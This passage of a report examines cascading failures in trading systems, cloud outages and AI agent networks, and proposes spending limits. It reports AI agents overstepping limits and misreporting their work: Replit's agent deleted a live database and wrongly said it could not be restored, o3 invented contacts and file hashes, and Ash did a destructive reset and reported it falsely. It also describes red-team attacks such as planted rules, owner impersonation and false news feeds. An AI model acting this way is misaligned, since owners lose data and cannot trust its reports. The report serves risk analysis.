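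The engineers then suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and flagged orders meant for the new code were still arriving, so the seven servers began running Power Peg too. An agent network could fail the same way if a company returned one agent to an older model while the other agents kept sending it messages meant for the newer one.

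In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by over 10%. Some other investors who traded those stocks got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices to the market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders. The SEC said Knight limited its response to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

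### A seller that followed the volume

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated traders responded to one another, which makes it closer to a cascade than the failure at Knight, where one program kept repeating an error. That afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives the official explanation, by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the report's summary.

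The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the markets. Buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. These orders are a measure of liquidity, or how easily people can trade without moving the price.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

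High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon started selling too. Then they traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster.

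A simplified calculation shows how this could feed on itself. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands five times in the next minute. Selling 1,000 contracts then creates 5,000 contracts of volume, and the 9% rule leads to 450 more sales. Those lead to about 200 more, and the effect dies out. But if each contract changes hands 15 times, 1,000 sales lead to 1,350, then to about 1,800, and so on. The tipping point is 1/0.09, or about 11 trades per contract sold. As in the growth condition of Xie and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether each round produces more of the problem than the last. The real market was more complicated, since much of the volume had other causes.

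By 2:45 p.m., the waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-Mini market, automatically halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to rise.

The fund's algorithm kept selling during the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, when it finished. On average, it sold about 2,600 contracts a minute while prices were falling and 7,000 a minute while they were rising. The rate of selling alone can't explain the crash, because prices rose despite much faster selling once the buyers had returned.

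### When every firm pauses at once

Safety measures led to the second part of the crash, in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond a set limit, and when the E-Mini plunged, many of these systems paused at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading at less generous prices, and a significant number left the market completely.

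Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers that the market depended on. This resembles a common-mode failure, except that the shared cause was a price drop and each firm's safeguard worked as intended. If several agents in a network stop whenever they receive an unusual input, a single bad input could shut them all down, which is a problem if other agents depend on their work.

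Sell orders kept arriving, and some met only "stub quotes", prices that dealers post far from the market because they must always quote something. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Other shares traded at up to $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

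Unlike most agent networks, the exchanges could undo trades after the fact. But they cancelled only the most extreme ones, and many traders found the process unclear. Some told the regulators that this uncertainty made them less willing to trade. A company that plans to reverse its agents' mistakes should decide in advance which actions it will reverse.

### Disputes over the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the official account from the start. Later researchers mostly refined it. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that linked each trade to an account. They found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't start it. They made it worse because they often bought or sold the last few contracts available at a price just before the price moved, which left fewer for slower traders, including those who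 normally steady the market. Some of the researchers had worked for the CFTC, and the official report partly relied on an early version of their analysis, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders with no intention of trading. They said he had placed large sell orders too far from the current price to be filled, to make it look as if many people wanted to sell. Aldrich and colleagues studied the full list of E-Mini orders to the millisecond. Orders that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices, so they concluded that Sarao's orders very probably didn't cause the crash. Like the official report, they blame the large sale and the unsettled market. They accept that they can't rule out every other explanation, because they had no access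 to the algorithms running that day and the day can't be rerun.

Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second halt caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began to arrive late around the time the crash started. Shortly after the halt, the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed started to label the reports as late. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell old prices from new ones, because the halt gave them time to think, or both. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary, and the regulators didn't consider data delays the main cause of the crash. Still, the finding makes the flash crash weaker evidence for trading halts than it first appears.

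Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" for the crash, and the later evidence supports him. This matters when investigating a failure in an agent network, because the first unusual action in the record might have been harmless on most other days.

### Markets made of language-model traders

Language-model traders are already in use. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) cites a ChatGPT-based portfolio on the investment app Autopilot. Lopez-Lira also warns that many agents built on similar models might react to events in the same way and make markets less stable. This warning is a prediction, and the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations.

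Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market for language models. The agents trade in rounds because the models are too slow to trade continuously. In each round, the software shuffles the agents' orders, so no agent always goes first, and matches buyers with sellers. The shares pay dividends, and agents can trade them at the current market price or set a price limit. Each agent gets instructions in plain English to act as, for example, a value investor, who looks for underpriced shares, or a momentum trader, who follows price trends.

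The agents followed their instructions consistently, even when this lost them money. The market produced bubbles or reacted too slowly to news, depending on the mix of agents. An agent that keeps to its strategy despite losses is predictable and therefore easier to test, but something other than its losses has to stop it.

The simulation can't reproduce what happened at Knight because its software checks that each agent has enough cash or shares before it trades, and cuts the order if it doesn't. Knight's router had no such check. A simulation with a strict spending limit may therefore make language-model traders look safer than they would be in a company without one.

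Other experiments suggest that AI traders don't necessarily follow the crowd more than people do. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of market experiment in which human participants have often created bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices close to the shares' fundamental value, which is the value of their future payments. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), some markets each had 20 copies of one model, which received the same prompt and traded independently without knowing who else was trading. In other markets, different models competed with one another.

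Yet the language models' final portfolios were also more alike than those of human traders. That doesn't matter much while their shared view is right. Lopez-Lira's paper includes an agent that values a share by dividing its expected dividend, $1.40, by an interest rate of 5%, which gives $28. The share costs $29, so the agent offers to sell. Suppose 20 agents use the same model and formula, and an unannounced update makes them all assume a rate of 4%. They now value the share at $35, and all 20 want to buy at $29. Nobody wants to sell, so either trading stops or the price jumps towards $35. The effect on the price is similar to what would happen if the agents had copied one another.

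Communication between agents probably matters too. The survey also describes TwinMarket, a simulation that connects agents through a news system and a social network. It produced cycles of boom and bust, and rumours and influential agents could push the whole market into irrational behaviour. The markets of 20 copies had no social network to spread rumours. The comparison suggests that communication encourages herding, but doesn't prove it, because the two simulations differ in other ways.

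A market can also fail because the agents are too cautious. Vidler found that all trading stopped in a simulated market when the language model was even slightly reluctant to trade. The simulation isolates a problem seen in the 2010 flash crash, since a market without willing buyers can fail even if every agent has the correct price. If a provider's update made a popular model slightly more cautious, each user might see that as an improvement, even though the change could stop trading across the market. In the same simulations, adding human-like variation often led to a general collapse among the agents, which suggests that making agents more varied is not a simple solution.

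### One trader and a false news feed

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tests how a single agent handles bad information. The researchers gave each agent $5,000 to trade stocks in the NASDAQ-100 index at recorded prices from October, without fees. In one experiment, they left the prices alone but fed the agents false news about crises and breakthroughs. They tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own steps and tools, and a procedural agent, which always follows the same steps.

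| Result over one month | Adaptive, no added news | Adaptive, real news | Adaptive, false news | Procedural, false news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 4.67% | 4.92% | 0.99% |
| Average share of money invested | 74.58% | 84.25% | 68.84% | 26.94% |
| Largest share in one stock | 39.17% | 79.66% | 77.13% | 19.24% |

False news reduced the adaptive agent's profit from about $580 to $263. Giving the agent any news, real or false, led it to put most of its money into one stock. A cap on the amount in any one stock would therefore help a company limit its losses whether or not the news is true.

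The procedural agent's results look safer, and Yan and colleagues suggest that its fixed steps partly protected it. It also kept almost three quarters of its money in cash, which would limit its losses whatever the news. No procedural agent received real news for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much the false news affected this one. One month is also a short test, especially when even the misled agents made money.

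In another experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the agent's sources of prices and news with a counterfeit service. The service worked normally until a set date, then reported a crash and a recovery that hadn't happened. The agent's trading tool kept working, and the agent bought heavily on the day of the false crash and sold everything the next day. The invented fund also had false data and a working connection to the market.

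These tests can show how one agent's mistake leads to bad trades, but they can't show a market cascade, because the prices are recorded and don't change when the agent trades. Prices in the simulated markets do respond to the agents, but the traders and rules are much simpler than those of a real exchange.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers that connect to an exchange to have controls designed to block duplicate orders, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker, so a customer's AI agent should face the same checks as a person.

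Either the limit or the duplicate check would probably have stopped Knight's router early. A price collar, which rejects orders too far from the current market price, would have helped less. Knight had one, set at 9.5%, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had. The problem was the number of unwanted orders, most of which were probably too close to the market price for the collar to reject even if it had applied.

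The table compares how these and other safeguards would probably have worked in both cases and against the invented fund's $10 million purchase.

| Safeguard | Knight Capital | Flash crash | Invented fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total exposure | Stops the router early | Little help, because the company meant to sell this much | Stops the purchase if the limit is below $10 million and uses the real price |
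| Duplicate check | Stops the repeated orders | No help | No help, because there is only one order |
| Price collar | Little help | Prevents trades at one cent or $100,000 | No help, because the fund pays the market price |
| Kill switch | Limits the loss if someone uses it quickly | Stops the fund company's algorithm | Helps only before the order is filled |
| Trading halt | Pauses only the shares that move most | Pauses the E-Mini near its lowest price | No help, because the market price is normal |

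A broker's limit would protect the invented fund better than its own limit did, because the broker gets its prices separately. But the broker bases its limit on what the customer can afford, so it may allow a $10 million purchase if the fund has $20 million in its account. The fund therefore still needs its own $1 million limit, calculated from a price that doesn't come from the data agent.

A kill switch stops a program from sending orders and ideally cancels those still waiting. A person or an automatic rule has to decide when to use it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Knight's engineers looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. If they had disconnected it first, they could have taken as long as they needed to find the cause.

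Knight's failure also shows that a rule doesn't guarantee a working control. The market access rule had been in force for a year before the failure. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the review mostly confirmed that the existing controls worked and didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the faulty orders had cost it, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

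Pre-trade checks are much less useful against a crash like the one in 2010. The fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts, and its orders were neither duplicates nor mistakes. Its algorithm would have needed a different kind of limit, such as a minimum price or a maximum number of contracts per minute. At the average rate of the company's earlier sale, the algorithm would have sold no more than 250 contracts a minute, about a tenth of its actual rate during the crash.

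### What a trading halt can and can't do

A trading halt stops all trading in a share or contract, so it can help even when every order is legitimate. CME's system is meant to prevent falling prices from triggering stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Each stop-loss order that executes can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

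Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an organised reopening, in which traders submit their orders together instead of racing one another. The pause interrupts the feedback in the E-Mini because high-frequency traders can't pass contracts around during a halt. Volume therefore stops growing and can't trigger more orders from an algorithm that follows it.

After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges also introduced halts for individual shares. If a share's price changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the US for five minutes. Accenture's shares would have reached that limit at about $36, well before they fell to one cent. Halts for the whole stock market already existed, but the fall on 6 May wasn't large enough to trigger them.

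When trading halts in one place, it can continue in another. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on as normal. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that regulators' early findings suggested this mismatch might have worsened the shortage of buyers. The E-Mini halt didn't protect individual shares either. More than three minutes after the E-Mini had reopened and begun to recover, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. This is presumably why the later halts for single shares applied to every US exchange at once.

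Halts could also encourage some of the selling they are meant to prevent. A trader who expects a halt soon has a reason to sell before it starts, and that selling would bring the halt closer. An AI agent that knows the rules could reason the same way, and many agents built on one model might do so at once.

The length of the halt also matters, because five seconds is a long time for a high-frequency trader but may be too short for a network of language models to check its information. The strictest claim checker that Xie and colleagues tested took more than three minutes per run. If the fund's agents had been trading in the E-Mini in 2010, they could have come out of the halt with their decisions unchanged.

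## Incidents in software and data systems

Exchanges record every order, so investigators can reconstruct a trading failure in detail. Other software failures leave patchier records, and people often call any large one a cascade. Three questions help to sort them:

- Did an error pass from one AI agent to another?
- Did the effects widen beyond the place where the error began?
- Did someone with direct access to the system document the cause?

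The table applies these tests to the cases in this section.

| Case | Error passed between AI agents | Effects widened | Cause documented first-hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village's invented contact list, 2025 | Yes | Yes, to four agents | Mostly, by the people running the project |
| Staged test with six agents, 2026 | In some trials | In some trials | Yes, by the researchers who provoked the failures |
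| Replit database deletion, 2025 | No | Little, beyond one customer's live data | Partly, by the customer and Replit's chief executive |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | No AI agents involved | Yes, to millions of computers | Yes |
| Amazon Web Services outage, 2025 | No AI agents involved | Yes, through dependent services | Yes |
| Microsoft outage, November 2026 | No AI agents involved | Yes, across Microsoft's servers | Preliminary report |
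| US air traffic outage, November 2026 | No AI agents involved | Yes, across the country | Preliminary findings |

The contact list error is the only accident in the table that spread between AI agents, and it mostly wasted their time. The larger failures involved ordinary software, but they show how damage spreads through systems that agents also depend on.

### A contact list that never existed

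AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and work towards long-term goals. Each agent has its own computer, email and memory. In May and June 2025, the agents spent two hours a day trying to write a story called "Resonance" and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" instead of replying that there was no list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the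 project's help desk.

AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, adds that o3 reported hashes for files that weren't there. Software computes a hash from a file's contents, so this made it look as if o3 had opened the files.

The false belief spread through a message, a shared file and the agents' memories. First o3 asked Sonnet to look up the list, and the file then made the list look real. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that the shared file system carried the belief from agent to agent without any message, but the same account includes o3's request. One of the people running the project told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated and "then you all recorded it to your memory". Deleting the empty file would therefore have left the belief in four sets of notes.

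Those notes may also explain why corrections had so little effect. An agent on a long project has to summarise its past work, then summarise the summaries. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* points out that after enough rounds only the conclusion remains, and the next agent takes it as given. A note that reads "we have 93 contacts" no longer shows that o3 was the only source. The explanation is general, and nobody has tested it on the contact list.

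Information that one agent shared didn't always spread to the others. Around the same time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the other agents a picture for the story, but they ignored the picture, and Gemini then seems to have forgotten it too. AI Village doesn't yet know why some information enters the agents' shared memory and other information disappears.

The four agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but using different models didn't stop the error. It wouldn't have caught the invented fund's wrong price either.

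The project's two accounts differ on the timing. In one, o3 invents the list after the agents have chosen a park for the event. The other, a timeline, mentions the list on Day 63, a week before they chose the park, and dates the operator's correction to Day 73. The correction was about sign-up responses the agents thought they had lost, so it may refer to a later version of the same belief. The operator's message is better evidence than the text around it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary, which is marked as possibly inaccurate.

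The size of the loss is also uncertain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that every agent lost more than eight hours. Four days at two hours a day is eight hours, so the figure can be right only if the agents did almost nothing else. By one count 23 people came to the event, and by the other about 25. Nobody can tell how many more would have come if the agents had spent those days on publicity.

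The agent that invented the list stayed in the Village until 30 November 2025, more than five months after the event, according to AI Digest's *o3*.

Agents in AI Village still accept one another's mistakes, but sometimes they object. In August 2026, the project described a task in which GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification and Claude Opus 4.7 instantly agreed to it. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to help DeepSeek-V3.2 impose a made-up performance measure on Gemini. The project chose these examples because they resembled an incident elsewhere, so they don't show which response is more common.

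### Six agents in a staged test

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to try to break six agents over two weeks. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and a shared chat service. They could run commands on their own virtual machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

The researchers ran this field test to show that certain failures were possible, and didn't try to measure how often they happen. Some attacks worked only after several failed attempts, and the paper doesn't list every failed attempt.

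One experiment began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop, in four ways:

- They asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
- They asked Ash to keep a file up to date and check it. It started two background programs that had no instruction to stop.
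- They asked Ash and another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but worked out the mistake within about six minutes.
- They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. The conversation lasted at least nine days.

The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, although it sounds the most alarming. The strictest claim checker that Xie and colleagues tested used nearly as many in a single successful run. The background programs could be a bigger problem for an owner, because Ash reported that the setup was complete and moved on while the programs kept running. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources but didn't stop the programs already running.

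Harmful instructions also travelled between agents. A researcher who didn't own Ash persuaded it to follow rules in an outside document, then changed the rules. Ash removed people from the chat server, tried to get other agents to shut down, and sent the document to another agent without being told to. Shapira and colleagues show that Ash passed the rules on, but a second agent obeying them would be stronger evidence of a cascade.

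After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as the owner asked Ash to spread a false accusation against a fictional person. Ash emailed its contacts, and several of them asked about the message within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but failed because the account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

In the same test, one agent corrected another. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira agreed. When they later shared summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was making the same requests of both and seemed to be probing their systems. Mira accepted the warning and said it would refuse such requests in future. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so agents that share a model don't always make the same mistake. Their separate histories and conversations may explain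 the difference.

But agreement between the same two agents could also be misleading. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, then reassured each other that they were right. To check, they relied on confirmation from the chat account that the impostor supposedly controlled. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have given them the same answer.

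Isolation failed far more seriously in July 2026, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another or with outside systems worked together to breach Hugging Face.

### One agent with wide permissions

An agent can do serious damage without misleading any other agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin wrote on X that he had previously told the agent to make no more changes without permission.

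The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. A company that has one agent report damage and another decide how to repair it would face the same risk when the first agent passes its report to the second.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate test databases from those holding live data. This change suggests that the main weakness was the agent's permission to change live data, which left only a plain-language instruction to protect the database.

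Lemkin and Masad provide good first-hand evidence of what happened, but the public explanation of why the agent ignored that instruction is much weaker. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had panicked. A language model can produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation for its actions, so this statement isn't a substitute for logs.

A case from the 2026 test by Shapira and colleagues resembles the Replit case on a smaller scale and is better documented. A researcher emailed the agent Ash a fictional password, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and the researcher approved this twice. The reset cut off Ash's access to its email, and its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the password was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

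Like Replit's agent, Ash took a destructive action and then misreported the result. Shapira and colleagues warn that later decisions may rely on the false record this creates.

This incident spread further the next day, when the owner asked Ash to post a summary of its work and Ash described the reset on Moltbook. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, although the researcher had sent it willingly and asked Ash to delete it. The accusation has since disappeared from the site, and the paper doesn't show that any other agent acted on it.

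### One file on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike published a root cause analysis the following month.

CrowdStrike's software looks for signs of attack using rules that the company sends out in small files, often several times a day. A new type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. This did no harm until 19 July, when CrowdStrike sent out the first file with a rule that used the 21st. The program then tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

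CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing each time they restarted, so they couldn't download the correction. Staff often had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

The crashes were a common-mode failure. No computer passed the error to another, so disconnecting them from one another would have made no difference once they had the file. The damage then spread as airlines, hospitals and banks lost computers that their other work depended on.

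The case also shows a limit of version pinning. Some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on the main program, but that setting didn't apply to the rule files, so they received the faulty file too.

A canary release would probably have caught this fault quickly, because affected computers crashed soon after they loaded the file. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automated check, partly because the check was based on the wrong assumption that the program would supply all 21 values. At the time, the company released these files to all customers at once. After the failure, it began releasing them in stages.

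### Automation that removed its own address

The Amazon Web Services outage of 19–20 October 2025 began with one error that spread through other services. Amazon traced the outage to DynamoDB, a database service in its Northern Virginia region. Many of Amazon's other services there depend on DynamoDB.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in a directory of network addresses. Amazon keeps this directory current with two kinds of software. One creates plans that list the right addresses, and several copies of the other apply the plans independently.

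On the night of the outage, one copy was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that newer plan with its old one. The other copy then cleaned up outdated plans and deleted the old one, which was now in use. This left the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB, and the automation couldn't repair it.

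Each program followed its rules, but the slow copy acted on the result of an earlier check that was no longer correct. An AI agent that checks an account balance, spends ten minutes planning and then makes a payment could fail in the same way.

Engineers restored DynamoDB after just under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for another eleven. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew its connection to each of them regularly, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many connections at once that many attempts expired before they finished. These went back into the queue and made it longer. Engineers had to limit new requests and restart parts of the system.

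Automatic health checks, another safeguard, then made things worse. Some new virtual machines started before their network settings had arrived, so the checks treated them as faulty and removed them from service, then put them back when a later check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which began to remove healthy capacity too. As in the flash crash, a reasonable precaution took away resources when users most needed them. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removal.

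Repairing the seed error was necessary here, but it didn't stop the cascade. The same thing can happen in an agent network if every agent resumes its postponed work at the same time.

### The outages of November 2026

People can easily mistake unrelated failures for an AI cascade, as happened in November 2026. The New Indian Express' *Who's minding the tolling bells?* lists eight failures between 12 and 22 November, affecting Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, the payroll company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the National Security Agency, Apple and Delta. Some people suspected AI or a coordinated attack, and others began to buy generators and emergency supplies.

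Officials gave more ordinary explanations. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarises the early findings on the two best-documented cases.

Microsoft found a software defect that had been in its network gateway servers since July. On 12 November, a routine transfer of Teams traffic increased the load on the servers while about 14% of their capacity was already unavailable for another reason. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others, until more than 80% were unresponsive. If a fifth of the servers had received all the traffic, each would have faced five times its normal load. Microsoft said that neither AI agents nor a cyberattack had caused the outage.

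This was still a cascade. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, failed along with email because both relied on the same infrastructure. A company with agents built on such a service could see them all fail together and wrongly blame the model.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flight departures across the US on 13 November after its older communications equipment became unstable. The equipment had received around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at a site in Arkansas. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related", although investigators hadn't yet identified the defective equipment.

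Later reports didn't overturn these findings. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays a Guardian article from around 22 November, attributes the air traffic failure to a single faulty router in Arkansas and describes the outages as coincidental. It gives a total of more than 18,000 cancelled flights, while the FAA counted about 12,500 on 13 November alone. It also dates the air traffic failure to 12 November and Microsoft's outage to days later, which conflicts with the official account.

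AI may have played an indirect part in some of the other outages. According to a report cited in *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), bank executives and National Security Agency officials told lawmakers that rushed patches for security flaws found by AI tools had contributed to some of that week's failures. If so, AI increased the pressure on the people who maintain the systems, but no error passed from one AI agent to another.

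VandeHei and Allen go further and say the outages are most likely the first true wave of unintended consequences of powerful AI. But they attribute the air traffic failure to workers replacing old copper wires with fibre. The claim about patches is plausible for some of the outages, but it is third-hand and doesn't fit the published findings on Microsoft or the FAA. The outages happened within a few days of each other, but they could have had different causes.

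### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because they rarely include the number of systems that ran without trouble. Ten publicly known cascades in a year would mean one for every 100 agent networks if companies ran 1,000 networks, but one for every 100,000 if they ran a million. A rise from ten incidents to twenty could mean that agents had become less reliable, that companies were running twice as many networks, or that more people were reporting problems.

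The shortage of documented cascades is hard to interpret because companies seldom connected their agents on purpose in mid-2026, so there were few networks in which a cascade could happen. Even if 300 networks ran for a year without a reported cascade, the true rate could be as high as about 1% a year, assuming that every cascade would have been noticed and reported.

Many cases probably stay private. The AI Village and the test by Shapira and colleagues are unusually open because their organisers wanted people to see what the agents did. A company whose agents corrupt its customer records has good reasons to fix the records quietly. Bajaj's estimate of what monitoring misses covers only incidents that later became public, so it doesn't help to count the private ones.

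Near misses are even harder to find. In one two-week period, Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* says that most contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. In a company, the undelivered emails might never have appeared in an incident report, although the same agents with correct addresses could have misled hundreds of people.

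Even a detailed investigation may not identify a single cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives three reasons: the record may be incomplete, a complete record may still leave the decisive step unclear, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Investigators could blame o3 for inventing the contact list, Sonnet for creating the file, or all four agents for ignoring corrections, and that decision affects which repair they choose.

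Incident reports also can't show what would have happened without the agent. People delete live databases too, and a technician's mistake set off the failure at Knight Capital. To find out whether agents make such accidents more likely, researchers would need to compare similar work by people and agents with the same permissions, counting successes as well as failures. They would also need to count the mistakes that agents prevent, such as the one Doug pointed out to Mira, which rarely lead to an incident report.

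## Boundaries that limit what agents can damage

After its coding agent deleted a customer's live database, Replit promised to keep test databases separate from live ones. The agent may still run a destructive command, but the command would hit test data. Many other limits also sit outside the agents, in the accounts, counters and queues that their actions pass through. A spending limit holds whether an agent misread a price, ran on a changed model or obeyed a malicious instruction, so the owner doesn't have to predict which will happen.

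### Twenty agents and a 90-second mistake

Suppose a company runs 20 trading agents on one model, and each normally places about four $2,000 orders an hour. An unannounced update makes every agent place five such orders a second, and it takes someone 90 seconds to stop them. By then the agents have ordered $18 million worth of shares, at a rate of $200,000 a second.

The company could have set an hourly limit for each agent, for all the agents together, or both.

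| Hourly limit | Most bad orders if all 20 agents fail | Most bad orders if one agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18 million | $900,000 |
| $50,000 for each agent | $1 million | $50,000 |
| $250,000 for all agents together | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Both limits | $250,000 | $50,000 |

The individual limit of $50,000 gives each agent room for an unusually busy hour. Because the update affects all 20 agents, they could all reach that limit in the same hour, so the worst case under individual limits alone is $1 million. With 200 agents, it would be $10 million. If the agents failed independently, two of them would rarely reach the limit in the same hour, and the company might reasonably treat $50,000 as its worst case. The shared limit stays at $250,000 however many agents there are. It can be this low because the agents are seldom all busy at once, and their normal total is only about $160,000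 an hour.

A shared limit is harder to build because software has to deduct each order from one common balance before the order goes out. If the agents check a balance that is half a second out of date, they can place another $100,000 of orders after the money runs out. A single faulty agent can also use up the whole balance in 25 seconds and block the other 19, so the company needs both limits. If the limits reset every hour, another $250,000 of faulty orders can follow in the next hour, so reaching a limit should stop the agents until a person restarts them.

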